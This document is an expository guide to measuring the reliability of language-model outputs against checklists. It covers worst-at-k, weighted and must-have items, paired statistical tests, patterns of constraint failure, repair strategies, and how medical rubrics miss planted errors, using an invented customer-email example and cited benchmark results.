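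*CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in data-science agents, credits worst-at-k to Arora and colleagues, who published OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench in May 2025. Later that year, Wang, Tang and colleagues applied the measure to 60 medical cases in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*. They drew ten responses to each case from six models and had DeepSeek-R1 score them from 0 to 1.

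All six models did considerably worse as k grew. DeepSeek-R1, which was also the judge, scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for k from 1 to 3, but only about 0.4 at k = 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds of their scores by k = 10, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, did best but still lost about a third of its score. Several of the researchers, including the first author, work for the company that makes MedGPT, so an independent test would be more convincing. Newer models have since replaced the general-purpose ones.

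With ten responses per case, worst-at-10 is the lowest of the ten scores. If the judge wrongly gives one response a zero, the whole case scores zero. A smaller k is less sensitive to a single error and is often closer to what a user will see. For a patient who asks a question twice, worst-at-2 is more relevant than worst-at-10.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports three other measures of the low end: the lowest score over all runs, the average of the worst 20% of runs, and the share of runs that reach a threshold, set at 0.9 by default and also reported at 0.5. For the first model's emails, the lowest score and the average of the worst two are both 0.833. The share that reach the threshold is 40% at 0.9 and 100% at 0.5, so the model looks poor or flawless depending on the threshold. The lowest score can never rise as the tester draws more samples, so a model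 sampled 50 times may look worse than an identical model sampled ten times. Worst-at-k avoids this problem because k stays the same however many samples there are.

### Weights and must-have items

So far every item has counted equally, although naming the wrong cause is probably worse than writing 61 words. A tester can give item i a weight w_i and score each response as

score = Σ w_i m_i / Σ w_i

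where m_i is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". Wang and colleagues use this kind of formula for many of their cases. If three criteria are worth 5, 4 and 3 points and a response meets only the first, it scores 5/12, or 42%.

Weighting the items doesn't always make a serious failure show up in the average score. Suppose the shop gives the order number and the cause a weight of 5 each, because the customer needs those facts, and leaves the other four items at 1. An email with the wrong cause then scores 9/14, or 64%, and an email that is too long scores 93%. The average over the ten samples is still exactly 90%, because the larger penalty for a wrong cause is offset by the extra credit for the order number, which the model always gives. Worst-at-3 falls from 0.839 to 0.779 because it depends on the lowest scores.

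Some benchmarks also have negative items, which subtract points when a response does something harmful. Suppose the prompt also forbade the model to promise a refund, and the tester subtracted 2 points from a possible 6 for breaking that rule. An otherwise perfect email that promised a refund would score 4/6. An email that was one word too long and apologised twice would get the same score, even though those mistakes would cost the shop nothing. Setting negative totals to zero keeps scores between 0 and 1 but loses still more information, because totals of −1 and −10 both become 0.

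A response can also satisfy a prohibition by containing nothing. A blank email has fewer than 60 words and no exclamation marks, so it gets two "yes" marks out of six. An empty response earns more credit when the checklist contains more prohibitions.

Making certain checklist items compulsory can prevent an average from hiding a serious failure. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) does this for 284 software-engineering tasks. A coding agent passes a task only if it meets every must-have item and passes any automated tests. Negative items are also must-haves, so an agent cannot offset a harmful change to the code with good work elsewhere. The remaining items, such as whether the agent updated the documentation, help describe quality but don't affect whether the agent passes.

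In one task, the agent had to explain why a program sometimes sent email replies to the wrong user, and back this up by running the program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 67% of the checklist items and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 33%. GPT-5.4 did nearly everything, but never tested a reply that matched no contact. None met every item, so all three failed. That is the right result for someone who needs a complete answer, but the item marks are worth publishing too because they show how close GPT-5.4 came.

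Must-have scoring also doesn't remove the need for repeated samples. In *SWE Atlas*, GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's Codex software passed 43.5% of attempts, but it passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 using Anthropic's Claude Code, the corresponding figures were 31.6% and 14.4%.

For the email, the shop might choose the order number and the cause as must-haves. Eight of the ten samples meet both. The shop could report that 80% of the emails are factually usable and 40% follow every instruction. It has to choose the must-haves before sampling, as with the rules for doubtful cases.

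### Blank cells and missing responses

An item that rarely applies leaves mostly blank cells, so it has little effect on the average. Suppose only sample 8 offers a refund, and it omits the date that the earlier instruction requires. The model has broken that instruction every time it applied, but the extra "no" lowers the average only from 90% to 88.5% (54 "yes" marks out of 61). Reporting the item separately as "0 out of 1" keeps the failure visible.

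Blank cells can also distort comparisons between responses. An email that runs too long and offers no refund scores 5/6, or 83%. If it offered a refund and gave the date, it would score 6/7, or 86%, so the model would gain by offering a refund that nobody had requested. Counting full passes avoids this problem if a full pass is any response without a "no" mark, because items that don't apply then have no effect on the result.

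A missing response should not be treated like an item that doesn't apply. If the model refuses to write the email or runs out of tokens before producing one, leaving out that sample makes the model look more reliable than it is. The empty response should fail as a whole, whatever marks it gets on the separate items. *CausalDS* gives a failed attempt the maximum error on some tasks, where the error has a fixed maximum, but leaves it out of the average on others, where the error has no upper limit. For the tasks with no limit, the benchmark's worst-of-three score includes only those with a valid answer in all three runs, so a model that often fails to answer could have its hardest tasks left out of its score.

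### Ranking responses without weights

People may reasonably disagree about weights, but a tester can sometimes avoid choosing them by using Pareto dominance. Under this rule from IF-RewardBench, one response is better than another only if it meets every item the other meets and at least one more. Sample 1 is better than sample 5 because it meets the same five items and the word limit, so it would score higher under any set of positive weights.

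The rule cannot rank samples 5 and 8 because each meets an item that the other fails. Sample 5 names the cause but is too long, while sample 8 is short enough but doesn't name the cause. Under the shop's weights, sample 5 scores 93% and sample 8 scores 64%, but someone whose email system cut off messages after 60 words might prefer sample 8.

The ten emails form 45 pairs. In 24 of them, one email Pareto-dominates the other, and in another ten the two emails have identical marks. The other 11 pairs have no order until someone chooses weights. A longer checklist is likely to leave more pairs unordered, because each response has more ways to be better than the other. Dominance is therefore useful for finding comparisons that don't depend on the weights, but it usually can't rank every response.

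### Comparing two models

To compare two models fairly, the tester uses the same prompts, checklists and judge for both. Comparing their scores on each prompt then removes much of the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. In this invented example, two models each write ten emails for each of ten prompts, and the table gives the number of full passes.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Difference |
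|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| 9 | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Total | 61 | 81 | +20 |

Model B's full-pass rate is 20 percentage points higher. The standard error of that difference is 5.8 points, calculated from the differences in the last column. It would be 9.1 points if the tester treated the two columns as results from unrelated sets of prompts. The first figure is smaller because hard prompts lower both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels most of that effect.

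The tester can get a confidence interval with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For each resample, the tester draws ten prompts at random from the ten in the table, allowing repeats, keeps all 20 emails for each prompt drawn, and recalculates the difference. After several thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Here it would be roughly 10 to 30 points, although ten prompts are too few for the interval to be very reliable.

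Li and colleagues resample Thinkingbox's tasks in the same way, keeping all 20 attempts at each task together. Resampling single responses would count repeated attempts as separate tasks and so understate the error. Raghavendra and colleagues calculate their margins of error from single attempts, which gives ±3.3 points for GPT-5.4 in Codex. GPT-5.4 passed all three attempts on 29.2% of the tasks, so calculating by task would give roughly ±4.5 to 5 points. The model's lead of 1.6 points over Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code is well within either margin.

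A paired test measures how easily chance could have produced the differences. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) uses two such tests. One, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, takes success counts, drops prompts with no difference, ranks the rest by the size of the difference, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. In the example, the nine ranks add up to 45, and the single negative difference contributes only 2. If the models were equally good, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 1.6% of the time.

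The second test, McNemar's, considers only whether a model succeeds on a prompt every time. If b prompts go from unreliable to fully reliable and c go the other way, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and values above about 3.8 are significant at the usual 5% level. In the example, both models are fully reliable on prompt 3 and only model B is on prompt 9, so b is 1, c is 0 and the statistic is 1. McNemar's test finds nothing because it ignores improvements such as the one from two successes to seven on prompt 8.

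The two tests also disagreed on real data. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had agents attempt desktop-computer tasks three times each, then repeated the tasks with clearer instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose by a net 22, which was significant, but the average increase of 0.089 successes per task was not. For Kimi 2.5, the average increase of 0.141 successes per task was significant, but the net gain of nine tasks solved in all three runs was not. A tester should therefore decide in advance whether to measure how often an agent succeeds or whether it succeeds every time, and choose the test accordingly.

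Even when an improvement is significant, the new model can do worse on some prompts. A simple summary is the share of prompts on which the new model does better minus the share on which it does worse. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports this difference as Cliff's δ. In the email example, it is 8/10 − 1/10, or 0.7.

Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox before and after additional training. On 104 banking-support tasks, average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. The trained model did better on 69 tasks, worse on 28 and the same on seven, which gives a Cliff's δ of 0.39. Some of these changes are noise, since only 46 were significant when tested separately, and about five of 104 would be significant by chance if training had no effect. Over the whole benchmark, the trained model was hardly more likely to solve a task at least once in 20 attempts, but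 it was more likely to solve it in all 20 (pass^20). The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

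## Reading the pattern of failures across responses

Of the ten emails in the mark table, three are too long, two do not name the warehouse closure, and one has the wrong number of apologies. The right repair for these failures depends on their causes. The tester can rarely determine the causes from the marks alone, but the pattern of marks narrows down the possibilities, and a second round of sampling can often distinguish between them.

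### When every sample fails the same item

Suppose all ten emails from another model fail the checklist item for the 60-word limit. The tester should first read two or three of them, because the item may be faulty. If the program counts the subject line by mistake, for example, it will fail every email with a body of exactly 60 words. In that case, the tester can correct the program and mark the same ten emails again.

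If the emails really are too long, the next step is to measure by how much. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gives every response a partial score as well as a pass or fail. With a target of 50 words, a 48-word response fails but scores about 0.96. Emails of 62 to 66 words suggest that the model understood the limit but could not keep to it, while emails of 200 words suggest that it ignored or misread the limit.

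Rewording an instruction is a way to test whether the model misread it. A model told to apologise exactly once might write "We are sorry and apologise for the delay" in every email, treating the sentence as one apology, though it counts as two under the checklist. Both readings are reasonable. If the model passes once the prompt says "use only one word or phrase of apology", the original wording caused the failures.

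To test for a missing ability, the tester can give the model the constraint on its own. If the model still can't write a 60-word email without the other instructions, it probably lacks the ability. If it can, something else in the full prompt is interfering.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) reports a case of such interference. Its benchmark, StyleMBPP, adds up to six style instructions to 500 basic Python problems. One of these instructions limits lines to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to this limit 97% of the time when it was the only style instruction, but only 2% of the time when the other five were added. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. Someone who tested only the full prompt might have concluded that these models could not limit line length.

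The MIT License notice, which another of the six instructions requires, may cause these failures. Its usual text has lines of nearly 80 characters, so putting a comment mark in front of each could push some over the limit. Harada and colleagues do not test this explanation. Dropping the licence instruction and sampling again would test it.

### When only some samples fail

An intermittent failure may come from the model or, as in the earlier example, from the judge. To check, the tester can have the judge mark the same emails several more times. If the marks on one email change, the judge is at least part of the cause. If they don't, a person should still compare a few passing and failing emails.

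If the failures are real, the tester can look for what distinguishes the failing responses. Suppose the ten emails have 52, 54, 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 62, 63 and 65 words. The model seems to write close to the limit and sometimes exceed it. Asking for at most 50 words, while still checking for at most 60, might solve the problem. The tester would need a new batch to confirm this, because small changes to a word limit can also make results worse.

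Suppose that seven emails have about 45 words and three have about 110. The model is producing two kinds of email, and a slightly lower word limit may not help. Perhaps the long ones all begin by thanking the customer for their patience and then explain the company's delivery policy. The tester could specify the first sentence in the prompt and check whether the model still writes long emails.

### Why agreement is not correctness

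If a model gives a courier strike as the cause in all ten emails, the samples agree but are all wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate agreement from correctness in *CliniCARE-Bench*, a test in which AI agents investigate hospital records. Each of its 750 cases has a question, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

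When an agent attempts each case k times, Chatrath and colleagues define verdict agreement as the share of cases in which all k verdicts are the same. It has two parts:

verdict agreement = pass^k + share of cases with the same wrong verdict every time

Suppose an agent attempts 100 cases three times each. It gets 60 right every time, gives the same wrong verdict every time on 15, and varies on the other 25. Verdict agreement is 75%, but pass^3 is only 60%. Another attempt might correct some of the 25 variable cases but probably not the 15 repeated errors.

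Different systems can also agree on a wrong answer. In one case, a patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen, but the records didn't include a test of the fluid for infection, so the reference verdict was "lack of data". Of 16 systems that each made a single attempt, 12 answered "yes" and one answered "no", so a majority vote across the systems would have chosen the wrong answer.

Agreement can still help a tester decide what to check. The benchmark's reference verdicts come mostly from the majority vote of three models that had the full marking criteria. When clinicians reviewed a sample, they agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but only 18 of 24 split ones. However, the clinicians worked from the models' reports and did not search the records, so they could have missed evidence that all three models missed. A tester who sends disputed marks to a person should therefore include a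 few unanimous ones.

### How success falls as constraints are added

A long list of constraints can make it rare for a response to pass every item, even when no single item fails consistently. Harada and colleagues measured this with a second benchmark, ManyIFEval. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and paired each with one to ten instructions, making 2,160 prompts. The instructions came from 15 types that code can check, and a program combined only compatible ones. The tasks stayed the same as the number of instructions changed, so harder tasks could not explain a drop in success.

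The table shows results for seven of the models. The last column is the item pass rate raised to the tenth power, which would be the expected full-pass rate if the ten instructions were equally hard and failures were independent.

| Model | Full passes, 1 instruction (%) | Full passes, 5 instructions (%) | Full passes, 10 instructions (%) | Item pass rate, 10 instructions (%) | Expected full passes, 10 instructions (%) |
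|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 72 | 48 | 93 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 71 | 38 | 92 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 57 | 21 | 85 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 63 | 19 | 87 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 40 | 2 | 75 | 6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 80 | 8 | 0 | 55 | 0.3 |

Given ten instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 93% of them on average but followed all ten less than half the time. Most of the observed rates of full passes are a little below those expected from the average, partly because some instructions are harder than others. For example, if one item passes every time and another passes half the time, both pass 50% of the time even when failures are independent, while squaring the 75% average gives 56%.

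Harada and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying the separate pass rates of the instructions in each prompt. Their predictions for ten instructions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when they used rates measured with each instruction on its own, but by only two points when they used rates measured with nine other instructions present. So adding instructions makes each one harder to follow, but once the lower rates are taken into account, the failures behave almost as if they were independent.

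This explains the decline but is little use for forecasting it, because a tester has to run the full prompts to measure the lower rates and could then just count the full passes. A simpler statistical model that used only the number of instructions was more useful. It predicted the success rate with ten instructions to within three points on average when fitted to prompts with up to nine, but was off by 15 when fitted to prompts with up to five.

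One very difficult item can keep the full-pass rate low even when the average score is high. On StyleMBPP with all six instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 80% of them on average. If the six were equally hard and independent, 26% of programs would have passed all of them. Only 1% did, because almost every program broke the line-length limit. Better compliance with the other five instructions would have hardly changed the full-pass rate.

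A lenient judge can make the decline in success as instructions are added look much smaller. GPT-4o's responses followed all ten ManyIFEval instructions 21% of the time according to code checks, but 66% of the time according to GPT-4o as judge. With five instructions, the figures were 57% and 82%.

Vasileva tested newer models on a harder set of 36 constraint types, with up to 12 in a prompt and code checks for all of them. The average item pass rate over 15 models was close to

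72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

where k is the number of constraints. Each extra constraint therefore lowered the rate by about 8% of its previous value. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, fell below 50% full passes at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Constraints on structure lost ability about twice as fast as constraints on words. In the email, the word limit would therefore probably suffer more from extra instructions than the order number. If the shop doesn't much care whether the email ends with a question, deleting that instruction may be the easiest way to improve the rest.

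### Items that fail together

Checklist items that fail together may share a cause. Vasileva measured this tendency with the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes/no data that ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when two items tend to fail in the same responses and negative when they tend to fail in different ones. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the average was only 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. Most of the correlations that did exist came from features the constraints shared. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every item that depends on the sentence count.

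The link is stronger in the earlier hotel example, where long reviews and long summaries have a phi coefficient of 0.67. Both responses with long reviews are among the three with long summaries, but this would happen 30% of the time even if the failures were unrelated. If the pattern persists over more samples, asking for a terser style while keeping both sentence limits would test whether general wordiness is responsible.

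When one response fails many items, the tester should look at the raw text first. The response may have stopped early, or the program may have marked the wrong part. Vasileva asked models to put their answers between tags and marked the whole response if the tags were missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses, so reasoning outside the answer could enter the marked text. A few stray sentences could then break a word limit, a paragraph count and a ban on a certain letter at once. That may be why two of Gemini's scores were unusually close. It met 42.1% of individual constraints and met all the constraints in 39.4% of prompts.

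Weak correlations across a benchmark do not rule out a strong one within a particular prompt. Vasileva's figures come from many prompts with temperature-zero responses, whereas the email table contains ten samples from one prompt. Two constraints that are usually unrelated may be hard to satisfy together in a 60-word email because both take up space.

### Items that trade off

In the email table, every email over the word limit names the warehouse closure, and the two emails that omit it are within the limit. Perhaps the model has trouble explaining the delay within the limit. If so, fixing one failure could make the other more common.

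Chance could also produce this pattern. There are 45 ways to place the two emails without the cause among the ten samples, and 21 of them avoid the three long emails. So even if the two failures were unrelated, there would be a 47% chance of no overlap. At the same failure rates, 40 samples would include 12 long emails and eight without the cause, and the chance of no overlap would be about 4%. With 100 samples, it would be about 0.03%.

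The full-pass rate is also inconclusive. If the three imperfect items failed independently, about 50% of responses would pass every item (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8), compared with the observed 40%. But a model with a true full-pass rate of 50% would get four or fewer full passes in ten samples 38% of the time. A tester who examines every pair of items is also likely to find a suspicious pattern by chance, so it is best to confirm a suspected trade-off on new samples.

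Dropping one constraint and sampling again is a more direct test. The results below are invented and assume 50 samples for each version of the prompt.

| Prompt | Within 60 words | Names the cause |
|---|---|---|
| All six constraints | 70% | 80% |
| Without the word limit | not tested | 100% |
| Without the cause | 92% | not tested |
| Without the ban on exclamation marks | 72% | 80% |

Removing either of the two constraints makes the other easier to follow, while removing the unrelated ban on exclamation marks has little effect. The last row is a control, because almost any shorter list may be easier to follow. If removing the ban had also raised both rates, the failures might have come from having too many instructions in the prompt.

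Fifty samples per version give much stronger evidence than ten that a change reduced failures. With ten, the number of emails that omit the cause might fall from two to zero, but if the change had no effect, both failures would still land in the original batch 24% of the time. With 50, the same failure rates would mean a fall from ten to zero, and all ten failures would land in the original batch by chance only about 0.06% of the time.

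The judge could create a false trade-off by failing short emails for stating the cause too briefly, so the tester should read those emails as well. Vasileva's results are another reason for caution, since only one of the 601 pairs had a negative phi coefficient. However, she checked every constraint with code and excluded incompatible combinations, so her results are weak evidence about a tight word limit combined with an explanation that a judge has to mark.

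### Difficult combinations and real conflicts

Some sets of constraints are impossible to satisfy, so no amount of sampling will produce a full pass. *SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, counts constraints as conflicting only if no possible response satisfies all of them. By that rule, asking for one sentence in three paragraphs is a conflict, but a tight word limit is not, however difficult it makes the task. The earlier eleven-word reply about order 48213 met all six email items, so the email prompt has no conflict.

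Looking at pairs of items can miss conflicts that involve three. *VCIFBench* (2026) contains 100 impossible instructions about videos, 30 of which have three constraints that can't all be met, though any two can. In 60.5% of responses, models followed a convenient part of the instruction and overlooked or broke the rest. In a mark table, this could look like a consistent failure of one item, or like a trade-off if the model dropped different constraints in different responses.

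Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, also consider "soft conflicts", pairs of instructions that are possible but hard to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. They give a model each pair of instructions from a prompt, sample several responses and count how many break at least one of the two. They then normalise these counts, add them up over all pairs and divide by the number of instructions to get the prompt's conflict score.

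The average score rises from 0.24 for two instructions to 2.03 for ten, which Elder and colleagues take as evidence that conflicts help explain why longer prompts are harder. But each instruction has one partner in the shorter prompts and nine in the longer ones. The scores per partner are 0.24 and 0.23, so the average pair is no harder in the longer prompts. A difficult instruction also counts as a conflict. An instruction that the model never follows gets the maximum count with every partner, even if the two do not interfere.

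Comparing how often a model follows both instructions in a pair with how often it follows each one alone would be more informative. Suppose a model meets the word limit 90% of the time and names the cause 95% of the time when given each instruction alone. If the two are independent, it should do both about 86% of the time when given them together. If the actual rate is 50%, the instructions probably interfere with each other.

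A tester can repair such a pair by telling the model how to reconcile the two constraints. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this by adding a "bridge" constraint. For example, it might link "be concise" and "provide detailed explanations" with an instruction to focus on key information in precise language while keeping all necessary details. For the email, the tester could write, "Name the warehouse closure in the first sentence, and shorten the rest if you need space."

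The order of the instructions may also matter, although the evidence is mixed. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 constraints and found almost no relationship between position and success. Elder and colleagues tested up to ten constraints and found no consistent relationship. But in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), which used longer lists, most models followed earlier constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models did better on later ones. Almost all models got noticeably worse beyond 15 constraints.

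Position seems to matter more when instructions contradict each other. *ConInstruct* (2025) placed a conflicting constraint either before or after the original one and found that models were more likely to follow whichever came later. Reordering a short list of compatible instructions is easy to try but probably won't help much, and reordering contradictory ones may only change which instruction the model breaks.

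### Choosing a repair

If failures are intermittent, a shop can generate several emails and send one that passes. With a true full-pass rate of 40%, at least one of five emails will fully pass 92% of the time. If every email breaks the same instruction, generating more of them won't help.

Dong and colleagues tested this approach, called rejection sampling, on IFEval++. They drew several responses to each prompt at temperature 1 and counted a group of ten related prompts as a success if every prompt had at least one passing response. With three responses per prompt, the small models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both scored higher than the 71.0% that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored with one response per prompt. The gains levelled off at around 12 responses, probably because most of the remaining failures were on prompts that the models almost never passed.

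The comparison favors the small models because Llama had only one attempt per prompt. Code can also identify the correct responses on IFEval++, but Dong and colleagues warn that this may be harder elsewhere.

Extra samples help less when the judge is unreliable. Take the invented judge from earlier, which passes 97% of emails that name the cause and 40% of those that do not. If the model names the cause 80% of the time, about 91% of the emails that pass will name it. Generating more emails makes it more likely that at least one passes but does not raise the 91%. If the model never names the cause, the judge will pass at least one of five emails 92% of the time. The shop might believe it had fixed a consistent failure even though every email it sent left out the cause.

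Another option is to revise a response that has already failed. Elder and colleagues call this "instruction boosting" and tested several versions on 538 prompts with two to ten instructions. In the simplest version, a judge lists the broken instructions and the model rewrites the response to fix them. In the most effective version, the model writes five revisions and a judge picks the one that seems to follow the most instructions.

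With ten instructions, the second version raised the share of individual instructions that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct followed from 66% to 70%. The largest gain with two instructions was seven percentage points, for Mixtral-8x22B. Choosing among the same kind of revisions with exact code checks would have raised Llama's score to 75%, so about half of the possible gain was lost by using the judge, which was right only 73% of the time.

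Revising worked better than choosing among five new responses. This makes sense for the email, since cutting four words from a 64-word draft is easier than writing another and hoping it is short enough. But a revision can also introduce a new failure. With ten instructions, seven of the 538 revised responses no longer addressed the original request, although the first drafts had. The shop should therefore check the revised email against every item, including whether it is still an email to the customer.

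In Vasileva's tests, full passes collapsed as the list of instructions grew. Self-correction and choosing the best of five responses each delayed the collapse by only one or two constraints, and planning before writing did not delay it at all.

Sampling more responses usually won't fix a consistent failure. If the model never includes the order number, the shop's software can insert it. If the prompt is ambiguous, rewording it may be enough. If the model can't follow the instruction, the shop can use a different model or train the current one.

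Dong and colleagues got mixed results from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on a general set of instructions slightly lowered its reliability on IFEval++. Training on prompts closely related to the benchmark raised its score on all ten related prompts from 34.8% to more than 45%. But these training prompts, like the test prompts, were rewritten from IFEval, and the researchers removed only exact matches between the two sets. The model may therefore have improved on those particular tasks without becoming equally reliable on new ones.

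## Failures that a checklist does not record

A response can meet every item on a checklist and still be useless to the person who asked for it. The following email meets all six items of the original list, as well as the seventh item about being an email to the customer:

> Dear Ms Patel, order 48213 is late because our warehouse closed. We are sorry for the delay. Your parcel will arrive on Friday. Would you like updates by text?

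The model was not given a delivery date, so it made one up (Friday). The checklist does not record this failure because the tester did not expect it and wrote no item that tests for invented dates.

Other emails could get full marks and fail in different ways. One might explain that the warehouse closed after failing a fire inspection. The shop would never want to tell customers this, but the prompt doesn't say so. Another might write "We are sorry that you expected it sooner". That counts as exactly one apology under the rule for item 3, but it blames the customer. A third might say that the parcel is still in the closed warehouse and end by asking whether the customer likes what was in it. Each sentence is acceptable on its own, so only someone who reads the whole email will notice the contradiction.

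Some of these are not strictly instruction-following failures. The sarcastic apology arguably breaks an instruction, but the email about the fire inspection does not. The shop would want to know about all of them before sending anything.

Drawing more samples doesn't reveal faults that the checklist omits, just as it doesn't reveal a judge's errors, because the tester marks every sample on the same list. Suppose 80% of emails pass every item and 30% of emails, independently of their marks, contain an invented date. Only 56% are fit to send, but the full-pass rate stays near 80% even with more samples.

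### Planting errors in medical answers

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rubrics miss a serious error by planting single errors in medical answers and checking whether the scores fell. It used HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a benchmark built from clinical cases posted online. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two other models decided which types of error could apply to each answer, and a type was used only if both agreed. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which did not see the benchmark's criteria, then inserted one error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. A program checked that the edit was small, and a judge checked that the error was present, could affect the patient's care and read naturally.

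There were 13 types of error:

- a wrong dosage, a wrong threshold (such as a blood-pressure target), a wrong treatment or fabricated evidence
- a wrong diagnosis, an unsupported additional diagnosis or a missed contraindication, meaning a treatment that is unsafe for this patient
- under-triage (telling someone who needs care to wait) or over-triage (sending someone to hospital needlessly)
- the omission of a critical step, or a failure to ask for information
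- overconfidence or overgeneralisation

Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. For each pair, two reviewers independently judged whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered "yes" in 80.3% of the 234 reviews and agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Most of the disagreement concerned fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. For the other nine error types, reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs. In one pair, the altered answer cited an invented study of 15,000 cases for a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent.

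A judge then marked the original and altered answers separately on the benchmark's own criteria.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher (%) | Same score (%) | Altered answer scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1 | 57.7 | 11.2 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1 | 76.6 | 7.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0 | 89.2 | 3.7 |

On all three benchmarks, most errors left the score unchanged. The first column probably overstates how often the criteria caught the error. A planted error should rarely improve an answer, so the last column is probably mostly marking noise. When the same judge marked the HealthBench answers again, the outcome changed for 13% of pairs. If noise favors each answer equally often, the criteria caught the error in about 20% of HealthBench pairs, 9% of LiveMedBench pairs and 3% of HealthBench Professional pairs.

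Some unchanged scores may be reasonable, since reviewers judged the error harmless in a fifth of their reviews. But harmless errors can't explain most of the unchanged scores, because the reviewers unanimously considered wrong dosages and thresholds important, and the criteria seldom caught either. The table shows seven of the error types on HealthBench. Its second column gives the share of cases in which a majority of three models found that no question-specific criterion concerned the altered content.

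| Planted error | No specific criterion (%) | Original scored higher (%) | Same score (%) | Altered answer scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 24 | 72.8 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Wrong treatment | 45 | 60.5 | 34.0 | 5.6 |
| Missed contraindication | 47 | 56.7 | 38.7 | 4.6 |
| Omission | 35 | 33.6 | 55.8 | 10.6 |
| Wrong dosage | 72 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 11.6 |
| Wrong threshold | 88 | 15.8 | 71.9 | 12.3 |
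| Fabricated evidence | 95 | 18.8 | 65.6 | 15.6 |

A physician writing criteria for a question about chest pain can foresee that the answer should recommend urgent care, but can't list every dose, threshold or invented study that an answer might contain.

A stronger judge helped only somewhat. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the original answer higher in 39.8% of pairs, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4.1, but it still scored both answers equally in 51.6%.

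Longer checklists did not solve the problem either. Scores changed more often on HealthBench questions with more criteria, but the additional changes included both increases and decreases. When the two scores differed, the original scored higher about 88% of the time on questions with the fewest criteria and 68% of the time on those with the most.

A criterion can also be about the right subject and still miss the error. When the error was a wrong dosage, the researchers counted a criterion as relevant if it mentioned the drug, even if it didn't specify the dose. Item 2 of the email checklist has the same weakness. An email that gives order number 48213 correctly and then asks the customer to quote "reference 48231" would still pass that item.

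### Specific facts and general questions

Farrow and colleagues also tested what makes a rubric sensitive to errors. They scored 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a set of medical questions, using three kinds of rubric. The generic rubric applied the same 12 criteria to every question, such as whether the answer was medically accurate. OpenRubrics, a model that writes rubrics, produced about eight fairly general criteria per question. RubricHub, a system that combines criteria from several models, produced about 29 per question, most of which named particular facts.

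The measure was paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher plus half the share of ties. A rubric that always scores the correct answer higher gets 1, and one that performs at chance gets 0.5. The table covers the 195 pairs in which the false answer was hardest to detect.

| Judge | Generic rubric | OpenRubrics | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.397 | 0.513 | 0.736 |
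| Llama3-70B | 0.500 | 0.582 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 0.580 | 0.792 |

With the generic rubric, the result depended heavily on the judge's prior knowledge, and Qwen3-14B preferred the false answers. Including specific facts in the rubric helped all three judges and reduced the gap between them.

Removing the 79% of RubricHub criteria that someone could check in a reference book lowered GPT-4.1's score on the hard pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. The remaining criteria, on matters such as tone and structure, often couldn't separate a true answer from a confident false one.

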